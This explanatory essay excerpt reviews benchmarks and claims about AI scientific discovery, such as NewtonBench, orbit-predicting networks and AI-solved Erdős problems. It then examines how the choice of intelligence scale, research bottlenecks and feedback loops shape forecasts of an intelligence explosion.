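Another objection to NewtonBench is that it tells the model in advance which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes. A model that knows a force depends on two masses and a distance, for example, may only have to try different exponents and operations. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that such tests barely measure the conceptual part of discovery. Its own simulated worlds have stranger features, including invisible types of particle, forces that change over time and extra dimensions. According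 to *EvoSCM* (2026), which also uses DiscoverPhysics, a model succeeds in a world only if both its predictions and its explanation are good enough.

Results from 2026 models show progress, but also a weakness in correcting theories. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how Google's small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails on NewtonBench and on a chemistry test. In about a quarter of the failures, the model identified evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. On NewtonBench, the most common failure was making claims that the model's own data didn't support.

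Yu and colleagues then had models keep an explicit record of their hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the questions still open. With the same number of experiments, accuracy on NewtonBench was up to 19.9 percent higher, in relative terms, than with the best rival method. The underlying models hadn't changed, so here too the score measures the model together with the software around it.

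Two other tests suggest that current systems produce good predictions more easily than good theories. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the best agents predict about as well as the human scientists whose discoveries they try to repeat, but they score much lower on scientific insight. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that models struggle to find formulas that both fit the data and make scientific sense. Agents sometimes submitted a law that was worse than another of their own candidates. EurekaBench's insight scores call for some caution because insight is much harder to grade than a prediction.

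### What a network that predicts orbits has learned

A neural network might predict the motion of planets very well without containing anything like Newton's laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

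They then tested whether it had also learned how gravity works:

1. They gave the network the correct gravitational force for a small share of the positions and trained it to predict the force at the others. A network that had found Newton's law should need few examples.
2. They used a program that searches for simple formulas to find the one that best described the network's answers.
3. They repeated this for five different samples of solar systems.

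The predicted forces were inaccurate, and each sample gave a different formula that made no physical sense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a simple predictor that had the true positions, velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned many local shortcuts instead of one general law.

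Something similar happened with the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always predicted legal moves often got the position wrong when reconstructing the board. Their incorrect boards still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones, so the networks had learned as much about the board as their task required.

In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the true force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. These models also did badly, although they could certainly have recited Newton's law. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and they used only five solar systems, so the result is weaker evidence.

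The main experiment was a little unfair as a test of the network. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets that don't pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were exact and the orbits gave no evidence that Newton's theory was better. The network also had no data on tides or comets that could have favored Newton's theory.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network received. Its internal values contained the size and shape of the ellipse almost exactly when it received the last hundred positions, and the force almost exactly when it received only the last two.

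The same kind of network can learn either Kepler's theory or Newton's, depending on how many past points it can use. The Keplerian version made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. A tester who looked only at prediction error would have preferred that version.

It is less clear that the second network discovered Newton's law. Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the third without calculating something equivalent to the force. They also acknowledge that they had to know what to look for inside the network, which never output a law. But their result shows that Vafa and colleagues' findings apply to a particular design, not to neural networks in general.

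### Training on the past

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed the more ambitious test of training a model only on text from before a discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. A model trained on text up to 1911, for instance, could know about special relativity and the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but not about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. If it arrived at general relativity, it would have improved on every theory of gravity in its training data.

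The test is hard to run well. Later knowledge can leak into the training text through misdated scans or the prefaces of new editions. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so a model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. The tester also knows the answer and can hint at it by accident. Even the question "could gravity be a property of space?" would give away much of the discovery. A model that proposed a thousand theories, including Einstein's, would still have to identify his as the right one.

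Attempts so far have been small. Researchers at the University of Zurich, for example, have built Ranke-4B for the study of history, in versions trained on text up to 1913 and several later dates. It has four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

FrontierMath Erdős applies the same idea to problems that nobody had solved when the models finished training. The solutions can't have leaked into the training data, so testers can use the strongest models. But the method works only when someone can state the question in advance and a computer can check the answer, and general relativity met neither condition in 1911.

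### Claims of new knowledge

The largest claim so far is OpenAI's release on October 6, 2026 of 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, which leave little doubt that the results are correct as long as the formal statements accurately express the intended results. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. The release is strong evidence of growth in derivation, and it probably contains useful lemmas and techniques too. Mathematicians will need much longer to work out which of these are new than Lean needed to check the proofs.

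Failed attempts can add a lot to the cost of such results. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten open problems for about $2,000, thezvi objected in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this figure left out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. In the official run of the Erdős test, Astra's two successful attempts cost $465, but the whole run cost about $20,000, more than forty times as much.

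Deciding who contributed what is also difficult. In early 2026, physicists used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in a calculation about how particles scatter. According to Anthropic (2026), people chose the problem and the special case to study, building on earlier work by other physicists. The model simplified their expressions and guessed a general formula that they hadn't found. The physicists then verified it. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may not be inclined to overstate GPT-5.2's role, but on this account the model made a real contribution by proposing a hypothesis within a framework that people had built.

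A similar question has come up about Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported on a research group in Copenhagen that says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the announcement is poor evidence that Claude can form new theories in biology, though the enzyme system may still be real and important.

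In a more controlled test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Running one of the questions again with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two papers are too few for a success rate, and authors may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the results match the pattern in the law-discovery tests, where agents had less trouble running experiments than drawing the right conclusions from them. Yu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agents can stick to their first hypothesis.

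### New proofs and new concepts

Mathematicians don't value all proofs equally. Epoch AI has mathematicians grade each problem in its collection of open problems by significance, according to *About FrontierMath*. The first problem AI solved was graded "moderately interesting". According to *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved it first, and models from Google and Anthropic could then solve it at least some of the time.

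Bloom used to object to treating Erdős problems as a test of AI, because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight variations on well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including the problem with the 1.2-million-line proof, and calls their solution a "watershed moment". He expects that solutions to the 68 on his list will usually contain important new ideas, but he and Adamczewski add that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. They stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statements for the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

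*AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that forms concepts on its own, starting only from positions and times. It introduces simple concepts such as mass before more complex ones such as energy, though the order varies from run to run. Physicists can grade these concepts because they already know the right ones for the simple mechanical systems it works on, but nobody has a comparable way to grade a concept that is new to everyone.

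Astra's answer to the first problem on Bloom's list shows that having a proof is different from understanding it. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member of such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the answer is no, using a sequence of specially constructed matrices. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this a more natural way to see why it works. Lean had already checked the result, so his version doesn't make it more certain, and it wouldn't raise the score on a test that counts solved problems.

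## How does the choice of measure change forecasts of machine intelligence?

Forecasters who agree on which machines engineers will build, and when, can still disagree about whether intelligence will explode, because they measure intelligence on different scales.

### The choice of scale

In an example from Hutter, the best available chess program improves steadily until it plays perfectly. If perfect play has an intelligence of I = 1 and the best program at time t has I = t, intelligence rises in a straight line and stops at 1. Scoring the same programs by 1/(1 − I) gives 10 at I = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so the score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Both scales rank the programs in the same order, and changing the scale doesn't change the result of any game between them.

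Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a program that improves by 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent. But he admits that a tiny advantage might decide who survives, just as a split second can decide a race.

METR's time horizon resembles the second scale, since halving a system's chance of error at each step doubles its horizon. If the success rate per step rose from 99 to 99.5 and then to 99.75 percent at regular intervals, a chart of the horizon would show exponential growth, while a chart of the success rate would show progress slowing. The stretched scale is well justified here because someone who needs a two-day task done cares how long a task the system can finish. But a system with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

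Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the history of chess programs to question Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion. In a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he noted that the programs' Elo ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. After a time T, it would be roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found it very plausible that machine design has such diminishing returns, though he did not claim to know that it does.

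Felten's argument also depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every 120 points doubles the odds. A program that gained 60 points a year would therefore double its odds against a fixed opponent every two years, which is exponential growth. Elo may be the natural measure of chess skill, as Felten says, but that doesn't settle whether a machine's skill at designing other machines would rise in proportion to its rating or to its odds.

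The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one number, behaves similarly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in ECI at about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, which would make the newer model almost nine million times as capable. They attach no importance to that number, and their main result doesn't depend on it.

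Even "accelerating" is ambiguous. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added each year, from relative growth, the percentage added. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses and reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Percentages make sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero. Elo lacks one, so a player rated 2,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,000.

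### Bottlenecks in research

Measuring how long research takes avoids this problem, since two hours are twice as long as one. Suppose derivation takes 60 percent of the time in a research project, and experiments and everything else take 40 percent. If derivation becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 of its former time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if derivation were instant, the other 40 percent would remain, so faster derivation alone could not make research more than 2.5 times as fast.

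If a better theory also halves the remaining work, perhaps because researchers can use it to work out which experiments to skip, the project takes 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26 of its original time, and research goes 3.8 times as fast. Making derivation another ten times faster without the new theory would only raise the speedup from 2.2 to just under 2.5.

Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue against an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

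This assumes the shares stay fixed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objects that when slow instruments limit progress, a sensible organization will invest in faster ones. He also doubts that instruments are the limit in most fields. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their machines, but most laboratories close overnight so researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking time is scarcer than equipment.

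A laboratory that works eight hours a day could use its instruments three times as much by running around the clock, but this supports only a modest speed-up. Beyond that, faster thinkers would have to wait for the instruments.

### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky's paper compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists describe a reactor by a number k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the total never exceeds 2.

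How quickly the gains arrive matters as much as their size. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms released late. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that rewrites its own software might improve at once, while one that needs a new chip factory or better laboratory instruments would have to wait for them.

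Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each small gain needs exponentially more computing power than the last. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and returns come quickly. His arguments favor an explosion, partly because evolution did not take exponentially longer for each step toward the human brain. He calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

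He still thinks speed is valuable for work that has to happen in sequence. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one statement every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 statements. A 2013 processor could perform about 10^14 operations one after another in a day. In 1996 he expected faster hardware to drive an intelligence explosion, but he no longer does. He now expects larger returns from better algorithms, and thinks an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for new chips. He adds that better algorithms could also make an AI think much faster, by reducing the number of steps each thought needs.

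The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, treats coding speed and research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) as separate inputs in its model. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month and five lead to improvements. With enough computing power, faster coding may let the team run 200 experiments and find ten improvements. Better taste may let it find ten among the original 100. Coding speed is a kind of derivation, while taste is closer to having a good theory of which ideas will work. If computing power runs short, only better taste can keep raising the number of improvements.

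### Feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their central loop, more capable AI increases research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, which in turn makes AI more capable. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. The computation needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

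Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the links multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate the first number at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is 6.5, because they assume that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as an equal increase in training computation does. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

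The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9 percent for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was unclear. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

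At 9 percent, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. If it stayed at that level, feedback would somewhat more than double the effect of any outside boost to research, but wouldn't keep accelerating progress on its own.

This calculation gives the same answer however one scores intelligence. On a scale with units half as large as the ECI's, each unit would add half as much to research effort, but the same improvement in algorithms would bring twice as many units, so the two changes cancel. But the calculation measures algorithms by how many times they reduce the computation needed. Whether AI capability accelerates, rather than algorithmic efficiency, also depends on a term that changes with the scale.

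The threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and they think the return has been rising. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop above the threshold might also fall back below it. Suppose that training has two necessary stages and AI can improve only one. Once that stage needs almost no resources, the other determines the total required, as experiments did in the example with instant derivation. The result would be a temporary "growth spurt". AI might also get much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at other work.

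Progress measured by calendar time can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a system as improving recursively only if its successor can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this continues from system to system. Suppose that each improvement takes 50 percent more work than the one before, but the amount of work that the available researchers and machines do per month doubles with each improvement. Improvements then arrive faster and faster, but the process isn't recursive self-improvement by this definition.

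None of these calculations separates better theories from faster derivation. Research effort could double because AI writes code faster, runs in more copies, or has better ideas. Cunningham and colleagues list research taste among the things they still have to model.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In the early 2020s, people at Anthropic wrote the code for new models themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files. There are now several measures of how far this has gone, and all but the first appear in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

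| Measure | Result | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Who does the work |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Volume, which is closest to speed |
| Productivity that workers report | 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey, about 4 times at Anthropic | People's impression of speed |
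| Computing power OpenAI spends on running AI for internal coding | Its share of research computing grew 100-fold in six months | Spending |
| Research decisions by Claude compared with people's | Claude's was better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the 2025 models | Quality of judgment |

The index measures neither speed nor the quality of ideas, though it sounds the most dramatic. A machine could lead a quarter of the work and do it more slowly than people would, or with worse results. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

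Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is compatible with the index. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. An eightfold increase in merged code can also have little effect on the pace of research if code was not the bottleneck.

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", that AI performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. Results on these tasks are a useful check on figures about code and spending, because the tasks are closer to what researchers need. But a flat result doesn't show whether the models lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out. It is also too soon to expect a large effect on overall progress, since the share of work that Claude leads was below 1 percent until early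 2026.

A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible offers more direct evidence about ideas. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1 percent of speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and its interviews suggested that most of this time went into ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models continue from a highly optimized version, with budgets of up to $10,000. AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

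This fits the metaphor in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches saves a lot of work at first, but soon runs out of apples it can reach. Making it pick faster means it runs out sooner, while a longer arm gives it more apples to pick. METR ran its contest at one point in time, so the results can't show how quickly the reach of AI agents is growing.

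### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing rapidly until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. A short burst of growth wouldn't be enough to take it that far. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed.

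Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty US-approved drugs. In the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen, so the industry had to spend far more. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, and that replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

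Thorstad also asks what it would mean for intelligence to grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing brought roughly linear gains in performance. This is a serious problem for anyone who equates intelligence with hardware speed, but less so for someone who expects progress to come from better theories or algorithms. Whether the gains count as linear again depends on the scale used to measure performance.

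Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance, even though he considered the difference between them relatively small. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

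Later work by Cunningham and colleagues partly answers him. Their model includes diminishing returns, yet progress can still accelerate if AI adds enough to research effort. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly researchers improve. The historical figures on drugs and chips come from human researchers, whose brains did not improve along with their products.

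Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the year after his article, has grown exponentially, but he could reply that task length isn't a measure of intelligence. Successive generations of machines could even become less intelligent by Alexander's ordinal measure while their time horizons kept doubling.

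His case is strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Most of his objections therefore don't undermine forecasts of a few years of rapid progress, and those years could still matter a great deal.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on general intelligence

Chollet questioned whether there is a general intelligence to measure. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argued that there isn't, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He held that intelligence is specialized, with an octopus good at being an octopus, a human at being human, and a Go program at Go.

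Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He accepts the theorem but says it has little to do with our world, because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern at all. In a world with patterns, some methods really are more general than others. He compares several ways of predicting coin flips:

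1. One method always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. It is ideal for one particular biased coin and bad for most others.
2. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of 1/6. It can learn the bias of any coin.
3. A person can also notice that heads and tails alternate. Laplace's rule would keep giving heads about 50 percent.
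4. Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a reasonably short program produces.

This is a convincing answer to the theorem. It also shows a kind of growth that speed can't provide, because Laplace's rule would never detect the alternation, however fast it ran. But even if some methods are more general than others, a machine may not be able to find a more general one quickly, and Yudkowsky did not claim to prove the whole case for an explosion.

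Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up outside human society never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that people have learned to drive cars and walk on the Moon, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for either. He thinks children need society because humans evolved in societies, which doesn't show that every possible mind needs one.

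Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero. People learn Go from teachers and a large record of earlier games, and even a very talented person who had to reinvent the game alone would lose to a professional. AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human in three days without teachers or records of human games. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between this and what people do in general, and points out that humanity also taught itself, since it had no outside teacher. But AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of Go and could play millions of games against itself at computer speed, while humanity had to work out the rules of its world as it went along and took many thousands of years.
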